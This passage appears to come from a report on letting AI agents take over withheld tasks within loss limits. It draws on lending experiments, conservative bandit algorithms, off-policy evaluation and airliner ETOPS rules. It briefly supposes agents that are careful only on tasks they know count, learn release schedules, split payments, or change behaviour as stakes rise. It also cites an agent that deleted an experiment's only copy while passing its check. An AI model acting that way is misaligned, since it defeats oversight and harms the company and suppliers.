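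Approving refused applicants at random is inefficient, since most of the extra approvals go to bad cases. Pacchiano and colleagues try to choose better ones. Their method adds a new applicant to the training data as if that person had already repaid, retrains the model, and approves the loan if the retrained model predicts repayment. An applicant who resembles many past defaulters is still refused, because the real defaults outweigh one invented repayment. Among applicants whom the current model rejects, the method was three to five times as likely to approve one who deserved it as one who didn't. However, auditors can't use these approvals to estimate the default rate among everyone refused, because the method selects the more promising applicants.

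### Approving refusals with a known probability

To estimate that rate, the lender needs to approve some applicants at random. Kilbertus and colleagues call a decision rule "exploring" if it gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval, which is the overlap condition. The lender can keep approving the applicants it trusts and choose at random only among those it would otherwise refuse.

Suppose a lender would refuse 5,000 applicants but approves a random 2% of them. Of these 100 borrowers, 7 default. Each had a 1 in 50 chance of approval, so each represents 50 applicants, and the estimate is that 7 × 50 = 350 of the 5,000, or 7%, would default if all were approved. The 95% interval is about 3% to 14%, or roughly 140 to 700 defaults. Halving the interval's width would take about 400 loans, of which 28 would default at the same rate.

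Here the weights cancel out, because 7 in 100 is 7% anyway. They matter when the lender uses different probabilities for different applicants. In general, if applicant i has probability qᵢ of approval and Yᵢ = 1 means default, the estimated number of defaults among all N refusals is the sum of Yᵢ/qᵢ over the loans actually made. Say the lender releases 6% of 1,000 near misses and 1% of 4,000 weaker applicants:

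| Refused group | Number | Chance of approval | Loans | Defaults | Weight of each | Estimated defaults in group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near misses | 1,000 | 6% | 60 | 3 | 16.7 | 50 |
| Weaker applicants | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| All | 5,000 | | 100 | 7 | | 450 |

The raw rate is still 7 in 100, but the right estimate is 450 in 5,000, or 9%, because the safer applicants were more likely to be sampled.

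This is the same inverse weighting that failed for bail because judges saw information that was not in the file. Here the lender sets the approval probabilities and a computer uses them to select applicants at random, so hidden information cannot affect the selection.

Weighted estimates also become unstable as the probability of approval approaches zero, as Chang and Wiens (2024) point out in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. At a 0.1% chance of approval, a single default counts as 1,000, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one borrower repays. At exactly zero, Chang and Wiens's own method, which fills in missing outcomes with a model's guesses, cannot learn anything either.

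### What two lenders found

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports the better-documented experiment, which the two researchers ran with a South African lender at eight branches in late 2004. The lender's managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The loans had a median size of $127 and ran for four months at an annual rate of 200%.

Loan officers first assessed new applicants as usual and approved 1,405. They then sorted the refusals into 787 marginal cases and 705 hopeless ones, which had problems such as suspected fraud or an extremely poor credit history. The hopeless cases had no chance of a loan. A computer randomly picked marginal applicants for approval, with probability 0.50 for those with better credit scores and 0.25 for the rest. It picked 325 people, and 172 of them got a loan.

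Of these 172 borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those the officers had approved normally. That is about eight more bad loans than 172 ordinary approvals would have produced. Even so, Karlan and Zinman estimate that the lender made about $32 on each marginal loan, so the evidence cost it nothing. They warn that the profit figures rest on debatable assumptions, and a lender charging much less than 200% would probably have lost money. A bank holding company absorbed the lender before it could act on the result.

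The experiment also shows how easily people can undo a random draw. Officers approved only 53% of the applicants the computer picked, partly because they had a financial incentive to avoid risk. The 172 borrowers were therefore those who seemed acceptable on a second look, and weighting them by 2 or 4 would not give the default rate for all 787 marginal applicants. If officers would have approved about the same share of the rest, the repayment figures describe roughly 420 of the 1,492 people refused.

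The Spanish loans came from the fintech company Monedo and turned out much worse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally refuse. Of these loans, 66% went bad (the borrower fell at least three months behind), compared with 39% of ordinary approvals. That makes about 1,300 bad loans, some 530 more than the same number of ordinary approvals would have produced. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of the loans to those applicants went bad, then between 73% and 84% of loans to the applicants it refused would have gone bad too. Monedo was therefore right about most of its refusals, while the South African lender was wrong about many of its marginal ones, and neither could have learned this from its ordinary records.

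### Reject inference: guessing the outcomes instead

Most lenders would rather not make loans they expect to lose money on. Reject inference is a cheaper alternative, in which the lender guesses how refused applicants would have behaved and trains its model on those guesses along with the real outcomes. The crudest version counts every refused applicant as a default. Other versions use the existing model to make the guesses, sometimes raising its risk estimates in case refused applicants are riskier than they look.

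Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine correction methods, most of them forms of reject inference, against Monedo's random sample. Only four ranked better overall than ignoring the refusals. One of their measures was how often a model ranks a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one. The figure was 80% for a model that ignored refusals, 67% for one that counted every refusal as bad, and 82% for the best method, which was their own. That method fills in an outcome only for refusals that are not too different from past borrowers and whose outcome a simple model predicts with high confidence.

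The guesses were more useful for judging a model than for training one. When the researchers used existing risk scores to guess how the refused loans would have turned out, their typical error in estimating that 80% fell from about 12 percentage points to 1. For an average loan of $375, with half lost on default, they estimated a gain of about $29 per loan from better evaluation and about $3 from better training.

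Guessing can therefore help, but the researchers could tell good guesses from bad ones only because Monedo had made the random loans. An agent's performance on withheld tasks is probably harder to guess, because those tasks differ in kind from the ones it already does, whereas Monedo's accepted and refused applicants would all have had the same task of repaying a small loan.

### Releasing an agent's withheld tasks at random

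A company could treat its invoice agent much as the South African lender treated its applicants. It would exclude payments it will never let the agent make, such as those to a supplier whose bank details have just changed, and would learn nothing about them. Small payments to long-standing suppliers would be better candidates, especially if the bank can recall them. The agent would prepare every payment, a computer would randomly select which eligible ones the agent makes, and a clerk would make the rest.

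The order matters if the agent might be strategic, because an agent that knew which payments were real could be careful only with those. A fixed schedule has the same weakness. Chase and Mehalel (2025) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a taster can achieve square-root growth in mistakes without randomness, but if a lender approved every fiftieth refusal, an agent could learn the pattern. It might also split a large payment into small ones to improve its chances. *Strategic Apple Tasting*, by Harris, Podimata and Wu, studies the human version, in which applicants for loans or jobs alter what they submit to get a better decision.

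Staff have to let the selected payments through without an extra check, or the company will measure the combined performance of the agent and the checker. The estimate also applies only to one version of the agent. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that applicants with the same features always have the same chance of repaying, but a model update could suddenly change an agent's chance of handling the same kind of payment correctly.

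Random release suits tasks that are numerous and have a small maximum loss. If the company withholds 5,000 payments on which a failure costs at most 100 units, it can release 2% of them, or 100 payments. At a 7% failure rate, it would lose at most 700 units on average. Even if all 100 failed, it would lose at most 10,000 units. The company can decide beforehand whether it can afford that, or set a running limit on total loss.

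Now suppose that failures are rare but ruinous. 1 task in 1,000 fails, and each failure loses the company 1,000,000 units. If the company releases 100 tasks, there is a 90% chance that none will fail. It would then know only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, which is compatible with an average loss of nearly 30,000 units per task. In the other 10% of cases, it would lose at least 1,000,000 units, and after a single failure it would estimate the failure rate at 1%, ten times the true rate.

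### The objection to choosing who takes the risk

Random approval exposes people to a risk that the decision-maker judged too high. Kilbertus and colleagues call it unethical to release defendants by coin flip. The harm in lending is milder, but a borrower who cannot repay may still face calls from debt collectors, a court summons and deductions from wages. The South African applicants did not know that a computer had selected among them at random.

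The reply is that refusing people also harms them. Karlan and Zinman compared everyone the computer picked with everyone it passed over, whether or not they got a loan. Six to twelve months later, those it picked were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and about 6 points less likely to report hunger at home, but they also reported somewhat more stress. The people it passed over had not simply borrowed elsewhere. The experiment refused nobody who would normally have qualified. The benefits may not carry over to other places. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, which reports a similar experiment by Karlan and Zinman with small businesses in Manila, found mixed effects. There was some sign of higher profits, apparently because owners let unproductive workers go.

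This reply is much weaker for an agent's payments. The borrowers asked for the loans and stood to gain from them, whereas a supplier gains nothing from being paid by an agent instead of a clerk, and goes unpaid if the agent sends the money to the wrong account. The company saves the clerk's time, so it should cover the supplier's losses as well as its own. It should also keep tasks out of the random draw if a failure would do harm that money cannot repair.

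## Conservative bandits: trying a new option within a limit on losses

The South African lender fixed its approval probabilities before it knew how the loans would turn out. A company could instead adjust the number of trials it gives an agent as results come in, allowing more while results are good and none after heavy losses. Researchers study this as the conservative bandit problem and have designed algorithms that provably keep losses within a chosen limit.

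In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average. The learner doesn't know the averages and sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so it has to divide its turns between the arm that has done best so far and arms it knows little about. Its regret is the total it would have earned by always choosing the best arm, minus what it earned. Standard algorithms keep regret low in the long run but can lose a lot at the start, when they try every arm.

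### The budget constraint

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company called Zonlex that wants to test new designs for its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue. The current design is the baseline, with average reward μ₀, and there are K new designs. If m₁ is the average reward of the design Zonlex chooses in round 1, m₂ in round 2 and so on, the constraint is

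m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t, for every t,

with α = 0.1. Because this has to hold in every round, Zonlex may not lose heavily in spring and make up for it by December.

The left side minus the right side is the budget. Each round of the baseline adds αμ₀ to it. A round with a new design of average reward μᵢ changes it by μᵢ − (1 − α)μ₀, which is negative if the design is worse than the baseline by more than the allowed fraction. The company therefore builds up the budget by using the baseline, then uses it to cover losses from trials. For the invoice agent, the baseline would be a clerk making the payment, and the new arm would be the agent making it.

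Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), does the following in each round:

1. For each new arm, it calculates the average reward so far and a confidence interval around it. The interval is wide for an arm with few trials and narrows as trials accumulate. An untried arm gets a lower limit of 0, the lowest average that the model allows.
2. It picks the arm with the highest upper limit. This is the optimistic choice, since an arm can have a high upper limit because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it.
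3. It calculates a pessimistic budget by assuming that every past choice, and the one it now proposes, is only as good as its lower limit.
4. If that budget is zero or more, it plays the proposed arm. If not, it plays the baseline, which adds to the budget.

The optimism in step 2 prevents early bad luck from ruling out a good arm permanently. A lender using this rule would probably not have given up on taxi drivers after three defaults in ten, because the upper limit on their repayment rate would still have been high. The pessimism in step 3 protects the budget, and it eases as the algorithm gathers data. As an arm's interval narrows, its lower limit usually rises, and the algorithm lowers its pessimistic estimate of the losses from earlier trials.

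### What caution costs

With a probability that the company can choose, Conservative UCB meets the constraint in every round, and its regret over n rounds is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is what an ordinary bandit algorithm pays to learn. The second is the price of caution, which comes from playing the baseline when a better arm is available. Halving α doubles this price, but it hardly depends on how long the learning goes on. With 100 times as many rounds, the first term is about 10 times as large and the second barely changes.

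Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler plan, in which the company uses only the baseline until the allowed loss has grown enough to cover the worst an ordinary bandit algorithm could do, and then runs that algorithm freely. This multiplies the algorithm's entire regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 40 if α = 0.05 and μ₀ = 0.5. Mixing trials with baseline rounds leads to much less regret because the learner can start trials early and stop when little of the allowed loss remains. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that meets the constraint has regret of at least order K/(αμ₀), even if the constraint applies only in the final round.

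The early algorithms were more cautious than the constraint required. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) simulated a learner that was given its exact budget instead of estimating it pessimistically. This learner's regret was almost as low as an unconstrained learner's, so most of the early algorithms' extra regret in that simulation came from loose estimates of the budget. The paper's improved algorithm bases its estimate on the rewards actually received, minus a margin for chance. It also looks for another promising arm that passes the check before it falls back on the baseline.

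*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) tests a version in which the learner finds out only which of two options somebody preferred. Over 10,000 rounds on each of 50 simulated problems, the conservative algorithms never broke the constraint, while their unconstrained counterparts broke it in nearly every setting. The constraint reduced performance most when α was small. At α = 0.05 or above, one of the conservative algorithms did as well as its unconstrained counterpart or better.

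### How many ordinary tasks pay for a trial

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) uses a simpler check, which allows a trial only if the constraint would still hold even with no earnings from that trial. Suppose the baseline earns 1 per task and α = 0.05. After 200 baseline tasks, the company can run 10 trials that all earn 0, because its total of 200 over 210 tasks is still above the required 199.5. An eleventh such trial would raise the requirement to 200.45, and the company would miss it.

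A trial that earns 1 adds 0.05 to the budget, as a baseline task does, while a trial that earns 0 takes away 0.95. The agent needs only 19 baseline tasks before its first trial, and if that trial succeeds, it can start the next one immediately. An agent that succeeds in more than 95% of trials will, on average, keep adding to the budget.

The same arithmetic works when a failure loses money, but the numbers grow quickly:

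| Reward if the trial fails | Baseline tasks needed before one trial | Failure rate at which trials stop paying for themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19 | 1 in 20 |
| −10 | 219 | 1 in 220 |
| −1,000 | 20,019 | 1 in 20,020 |
| −1,000,000 | 20,000,019 | 1 in 20,000,020 |

If a failure can cause a loss of 1,000, the company must complete about 20,000 baseline tasks, which takes 200 days at 100 tasks a day, before the loss limit allows a single trial.

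The company draws on the budget only when a trial goes wrong, so after the first 20,019 tasks the agent could keep making payments until one failed. An agent that fails once in 1,000 payments would, on average, build a perfect record of 999 payments, earning 999 units, and then lose 1,000. The constraint would still hold, because the company had saved enough to absorb the loss, but the company would have roughly broken even on payments that would have earned it about 1,000 units if a clerk had made them.

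The constraint counts total reward, so the company could build the budget with any work that beats the required minimum, including the agent's own invoice sorting. Sorting 20,000 invoices might build enough budget to cover the loss if one payment went wrong, but it would not make that payment any more likely to go right. People who give an agent more freedom because of its track record can easily confuse a record that covers a possible loss with one that shows the agent is likely to succeed.

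The algorithm in Cheng (2026), *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, keeps a ledger of how much loss the company can still allow, separate from the statistical evidence about each option. Cheng also considers a baseline whose performance is uncertain. If the learner puts one margin of error around the new option and another around the baseline, it can count twice an error that affects both. In Cheng's experiments, the algorithm fell back on the baseline much less often when it put a single margin around the difference between the two.

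Baseline tasks can sometimes supply evidence about the alternatives too. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) assumes that the baseline picks each option occasionally, so the learner gets this evidence during ordinary operation. A clerk's payments add to the budget but don't provide such evidence.

A company cannot avoid the large numbers in the table by rescaling rewards. The regret bound from Wu and colleagues requires average rewards between 0 and 1. If the company rescaled rewards that range from −1,000 to 1 to fit, α = 0.05 would permit an average loss of about 50 of the original units per task. Keeping the allowance at 0.05 units would require setting α to about 0.00005, which would make the regret added by caution at least 1,000 times as high.

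### Stricter and looser limits

The original constraint applies to average rewards, so bad luck could still push the company's actual total below the limit. Du and colleagues apply the constraint to the rewards actually received, and their check guarantees that it always holds, not just with high probability. This guarantee assumes that no reward is lower than the worst case used in the check, and that the baseline's reward is known or at least falls within a known range. The extra regret from caution does not grow with time.

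Garcelon and colleagues loosen the constraint by applying it only at checkpoints, since a manager may look at the figures only every few days. Regret gets closer to that of an unconstrained learner as checkpoints become less frequent. A weekly checkpoint would give an agent time to recover from a bad day, but a fast agent could do a lot of damage in a week.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, go the other way and require every episode, meaning every complete attempt at a task, to meet the limit by itself. Their example is a robot learning to walk, where a hundred good walks do not repair the damage from one bad fall. The learner can no longer save up a budget. Instead, it follows the new policy with some probability at each step and the baseline otherwise, and raises that probability as the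 evidence improves. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an AI agent is one example.)

In a single-step task with a 5% allowance, a new policy could act about 5% of the time if it might earn 0 instead of 1, and about once in 20,000 tasks if it might lose 1,000. This resembles the lender's random approvals, except that the probability adapts. The limit applies to expected reward, so the company could still lose the full 1,000 in the one task where the agent acts. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) sets the same kind of limit on each choice.

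For many companies, a fixed sum may be easier to manage than a percentage. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) describes an automated way to release new software to a growing share of users, with one loss budget for the whole release. After each stage, the method adjusts the next step based on the losses so far, to limit the risk of using up the budget. *SHPRR* (2026) also uses a fixed loss budget, in a setting where the learner can never go back to the baseline to rebuild it. It also caps the number of trials, because a learner that found a good option could otherwise keep sampling it indefinitely.

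### When one action changes what comes next

Each round of a bandit problem starts afresh, so a bad choice affects only that round's reward. An agent's actions can also change the situation it works in, and reinforcement learning studies learners whose actions have such lasting effects. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that a step can be safe in itself and still lead to a situation where the learner can no longer meet the constraint. Returning to the baseline may not help, because the baseline must then start from a situation it would never have reached. For example, if an agent corrupts the supplier records, the clerk who takes over will also pay the wrong accounts.

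Their algorithm therefore pessimistically estimates the reward from an entire policy before running it. In a simulation of a small stockroom, with 70,000 steps and 100 repetitions, it never broke the constraint. An unconstrained learner broke it often in the first 15,000 steps, especially when the limit was tight. But this caution can make the number of steps on the baseline grow with the square root of the total, whereas in a bandit problem that number stays roughly constant.

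The proof also requires the system to be ergodic, which means that the learner will eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. This is a reasonable assumption for a stockroom, where the next delivery refills an empty shelf, but it is false when money has gone to a thief and won't be returned.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the assumption that the learner can recover from every mistake. Low average regret is then not enough. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 tasks has an error rate of only 1%, but it has failed if any of those mistakes is fatal. Plaut et al. instead score a learner by its chance of avoiding catastrophe on every task, which is the product of its chances on each task. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each task has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tasks, and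 a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000.

Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what the mentor would do in the current situation. They prove that in general the learner must keep asking at a steady rate, or in the worst case it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe every time. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, and advice about one situation also applies to similar ones, the learner can ask less and less often while its total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

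*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that also has to earn rewards. To show why help is necessary, the paper describes a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to permanently high rewards and the other to permanently low ones. Without help or prior knowledge, the learner cannot tell which is which.

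Asking a mentor suits withheld tasks well, because a clerk can show the agent how to handle a suspicious payment without the agent making a bad one. But the guarantee takes effect very slowly. Regret can grow as fast as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With n = 10, halving the average regret per step would take about 4 million times as many steps. The proof shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but a company can't use it to estimate how long its agent would need supervision.

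### Checking a new policy on logged data

A company can also use logs from an earlier version of the agent to do some of the checking before the new version acts, which is called off-policy evaluation. It uses the same kind of weights as the lender's random sample, except that each logged case's weight is the probability that the new policy would take the logged action, divided by the probability that the old policy took it.

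Suppose the old version of a customer-service agent chose at random how to answer one type of complaint, giving a refund 80% of the time and a voucher 20% of the time. In 1,000 complaints, 16 of the 800 refunds and 20 of the 200 vouchers were mistakes. The new version would give refunds 40% of the time and vouchers 60%, so each logged refund gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each logged voucher a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The new version's estimated number of mistakes is 16 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 68 per 1,000 complaints, or 6.8%, so the company can reject it without running it.

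Now suppose the new version would give refunds 40% of the time and send money directly to the customer's bank account the other 60%, which the old version never did. The log contains no bank transfers, so the calculation includes only the refunds and gives 16 × 0.5 = 8 mistakes per 1,000, or 0.8%, compared with 3.6% for the old version. The new version looks much safer because the calculation leaves out any mistakes it would make on bank transfers.

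Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the error in such an estimate equals the expected reward from the actions missing from the logs, and that more data of the same kind does not reduce it. In their example, rewards range from −1 to 0, a good policy averages −0.1, and a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy takes unlogged actions at least 60% of the time, the standard method may choose it even with unlimited data.

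They consider three remedies: forbidding unlogged actions, guessing their rewards, or allowing only policies that rarely take them. The third worked particularly well in their experiments. When the unlogged action is giving the agent a withheld task, forbidding it just means continuing to withhold the task, and guessing its reward has the same weakness as reject inference in lending.

Logs can still make trials safer where the old and new policies overlap. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses a lower confidence limit, calculated from logged results, to decide when to deploy a new policy. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, by Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), adds a similar check to conservative exploration. Before each episode, the algorithm uses all past logs to make a pessimistic estimate for the new policy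 and for every policy it has already run. It tries the new policy only if the total of these estimates would stay above the limit. The extra loss from caution grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, but this guarantee holds only if every policy the algorithm might try overlaps enough with those it has already run.

The method is harder to use for language-model agents because they take many steps, and the weights for the steps multiply. If the new agent is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each logged action, a run of 20 steps gets a weight of about 3,300, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids these weights by training a simulator on logged runs and running the new agent in it. On several agent benchmarks, this ranked agents more accurately than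 the classic methods. Errors can still build up from one simulated step to the next, and a simulator trained on logs in which no bank rejects a payment is unlikely to reproduce a rejection well.

Two other papers on language models address weaknesses in the logs. *OTROPE* (2026) estimates a new model's performance when there are few human ratings and its answers differ from the logged ones. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies logs in which different models received systematically different cases, as might happen if people saved their hardest questions for the model they trusted most. It finds that choosing between families of models would still require a live randomised trial.

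*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest recent work to a loss limit for language models. The company runs a policy it knows to be safe, logs how often that policy breaks a rule, and states what rate of violations it will tolerate. The method uses those logs to calculate a cap on how many times more likely the new policy may be than the safe one to take any given action. With a cap of 3, the new policy could take an action up to about 3% of the time if the safe policy takes it 1% of the time. The method enforces the cap by drawing actions from the new policy and rejecting some of them.

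In tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on impossible designs. On medical questions, a related method in the same paper controlled the share of false claims in a language model's answers and kept more of the true ones than existing methods did. But the cap is a multiple of how often the safe policy takes an action, so no cap would admit an action that the safe policy never takes. A company could use the method to let an agent send somewhat larger refunds than before, but not to let it make its first payment.

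### Refunds, code changes and actions that nobody can undo

Conservative exploration relies on four assumptions, and how well they fit depends on the task:

| Assumption | Refunds up to a fixed amount | Code changes before release | Irreversible actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losses have a known limit | Yes, with a daily cap as well | Mostly | Usually not |
| Outcomes appear promptly | Some do, but fraud may take weeks | Test failures do, subtle bugs may not | Often too late to help |
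| The agent stays the same | Only until the next model update | Only until the next model update | Only until the next model update |
| A safe baseline is available | Yes, while trained staff remain | Yes, the previous version | Only before the action |

Refunds suit this method best. Suppose that a correctly handled refund request is worth $5 to the company and that a mistake loses at most $50. With α = 0.05, staff must handle about 220 requests before the agent can try one. Limiting the size of each refund is not enough, because an agent might refund the same order repeatedly. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which language-model agents overran their spending budgets. An agent stuck in a loop might spend only a few cents on each attempt and still run up thousands of dollars before an operator noticed. These incidents show why the limit has to cover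 total spending, although the collection does not show how common they are.

Delays in learning outcomes increase the reserve the company needs. If fraudulent refunds come to light after 30 days and the agent makes 10 trials a day, 300 trials are always awaiting an outcome. To be certain of staying within its limit, the company needs enough in reserve for all 300 to fail. Staff must handle 65,700 requests to build that reserve, compared with 219 for a single trial. The company could reduce that number by running fewer trials a day or by accepting a small chance of exceeding the limit.

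Fraudsters may also learn what the agent falls for, so that its average reward drops over time. Wu and colleagues analyse a version in which rewards can change in any way within known limits. In their result, the extra loss from caution grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀), which for αμ₀ = 0.05 means a factor of 400 instead of 20. A model update is easier to handle, because the company can treat the new version as an untried arm and start again. An agent that behaves differently once the stakes rise would also break the assumption that its average reward stays fixed, and the company might not notice the change.

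For code changes, the loss is small as long as the work stays in a separate copy and programmers can return to the previous version. Tests give a result within minutes. But a security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and until someone finds it, the algorithm would count the change as a success. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment but passed the automatic check, so the deletion would have added to the agent's budget. Once the code runs on live data and can delete that data, the change belongs in the last column of the table.

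Irreversible actions meet almost none of the conditions that conservative bandits require. The company often cannot estimate the worst loss, and if it can, it may take millions of ordinary tasks before the limit allows a loss that large. Returning to the baseline stops further losses but does not restore what the agent destroyed. The baseline can also disappear gradually if the company lets its payment clerks go once the agent seems to be doing well.

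A company can sometimes change the task so that the assumptions hold. It could let the agent make payments of up to $500, cap the daily total, and delay each payment by 24 hours so that a clerk can cancel it. The company would then know in advance the most it could lose, and could work out how many trials it can afford. The trials would show only how the agent handles delayed payments of up to $500.

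## Twin-engine airliners: using short routes to qualify for ocean crossings

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used failures of a single engine to judge how far from land twin-engine airliners could fly. An airliner can survive losing one engine, but one that loses both far out over an ocean will probably crash, so the FAA could not measure that risk by allowing the flights and counting the crashes. Airlines and manufacturers logged single-engine failures on every kind of route, and as the record improved, the FAA let twin-engine airliners fly further from land.

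The restriction goes back to 1936, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a guide for airlines. An airline flying an aircraft with two piston engines then had to show that it had landing fields at least every 100 miles. A 1953 rule kept aircraft with two or three engines within 60 minutes of an airport, and from 1964 it applied only to twins. The 60 minutes is now calculated for flight on one engine in still air.

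The FAA made the first exceptions in 1977, when it allowed 75-minute diversions in the Caribbean, according to its final rule on long-range flights (FAA, 2007). It raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985, in response to airlines that wanted to fly twins to Europe, and to 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes on some North Pacific flights, and the 2007 rule allowed even longer diversions in certain regions. Airlines call these flights ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes. They grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the rate of engine shutdowns fell by more than half.

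### What the record has to show

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the part of the US regulations that covers aircraft design, sets requirements for each combination of aircraft and engine. Under the ordinary method, the world fleet of that combination must have at least 250,000 engine-hours of experience, though the FAA may accept fewer if there is good evidence from elsewhere, such as a similar aircraft. The fleet must also keep its rate of in-flight shutdowns, averaged over the past 12 months, at or below a limit:

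| Approval sought | Most shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Average engine-hours per shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 |

A fleet with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can qualify for 120 minutes only if the manufacturer lists fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

These numbers are less demanding than they look. A fleet that flew 250,000 engine-hours in the past year would meet the 0.02 limit with five shutdowns. With so few shutdowns, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 0.006 to 0.047. A regulator could not reliably use the count alone to distinguish a fleet that deserved 180 minutes from one that barely deserved 120.

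The FAA also approves each airline separately, because poor maintenance can ruin a good engine. An airline normally needs 12 months of experience with the aircraft before it can fly 120-minute routes, and another 12 months on those routes before it can fly 180-minute ones. The FAA later accepted substitutes, such as experience with a related engine or simulated long-range operations, and has granted most approvals since then through this faster process.

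Small airlines have too few flights for their shutdown rate to mean much. In an FAA example, a fleet of 100 twins flying ten hours a day could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours, while a single shutdown would put a fleet of ten over it. The FAA therefore does not withdraw an airline's approval because of a high rate alone, but it requires the airline to investigate each shutdown.

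### The chance of losing both engines

Consider an eight-hour flight by an aircraft whose engines shut down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, or once in 50,000 hours.

1. Two engines running for eight hours make 16 engine-hours. The chance that one of them shuts down is 16 × 0.00002 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100 flights.
2. The pilots then turn towards an airport three hours away. The chance that the other engine also shuts down on the way is 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000.
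3. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.00032 × 0.00006, or about 1 in 52 million flights.

This is pessimistic in one respect, since it assumes that the first engine always stops three hours from land. At the other two limits, the same calculation gives 1 in 12.5 million for a rate of 0.05 and a two-hour diversion, and 1 in 156 million for a rate of 0.01 and a four-hour diversion.

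Nobody could have shown directly that double failures occur on fewer than 1 in 52 million flights. By the 3/n formula for a record without failures, that would take about 156 million eight-hour flights without a double failure, or 2.5 billion engine-hours, which is 10,000 times what the rule requires. The calculation needs far less data because it multiplies the rates of two fairly common events, both of which can be counted in the fleet's records.

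The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), an earlier draft of the rule, has a similar formula for comparing routes. The risk of two independent failures is proportional to L × D × E², where L is the length of the route, D the average distance to a diversion airport and E the shutdown rate. Because E is squared, halving the shutdown rate allows four times the distance to an airport at the same risk. The FAA concluded that at a rate of 0.01, independent engine failures no longer needed to limit how far a twin could fly. Other equipment sets the limit instead, such as the cargo fire suppression system, which works for only a limited time.

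### What stops both engines at once

The calculation depends on the two failures being independent. The draft rule calls shared causes, chains of failures and running out of fuel the biggest threat to long-range flights. Its examples include an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that nearly lost all its engines because of the same mistake in fitting a small part to each, and a Boeing 747 that flew through volcanic ash over Alaska, which damaged every engine. After one engine stops, the pilots also run the other harder, which may cause a worn engine to fail, so its ordinary shutdown rate may understate the risk during the diversion.

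The FAA counted ten multiple-engine failures caused by maintenance errors between 1982 and 2007. Two of the best-known incidents happened because the aircraft ran out of fuel. In 1983 an Air Canada 767 took off with too little fuel and had to land in Canada without power. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 had to land without power in the Azores after a fuel leak that the crew had not noticed. Both landed safely, which the FAA attributed to luck. Even a perfect record of engine reliability would not have shown either risk, because the engines worked until the fuel ran out.

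Even rare shared causes can dominate the risk of losing both engines. Defense Daily considered the case where 1 shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that affected both engines. On the eight-hour flight above, the chance of losing both would then be 0.00032 × 0.001, or about 1 in 3 million, which is 17 times the figure for independent failures. Better engines would also help less, because halving the shutdown rate cuts the independent risk to a quarter but the shared risk only to half, assuming the proportion of shared causes stays the same.

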